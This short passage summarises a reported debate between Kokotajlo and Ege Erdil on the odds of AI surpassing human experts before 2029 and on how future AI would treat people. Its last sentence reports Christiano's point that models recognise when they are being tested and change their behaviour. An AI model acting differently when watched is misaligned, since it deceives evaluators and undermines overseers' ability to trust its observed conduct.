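*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about whether rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent, but they agree that either figure is high enough to call for a serious plan. They also disagree about how future AI systems would treat people, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Christiano would give little weight to how nice they seem, because models can now recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour accordingly.
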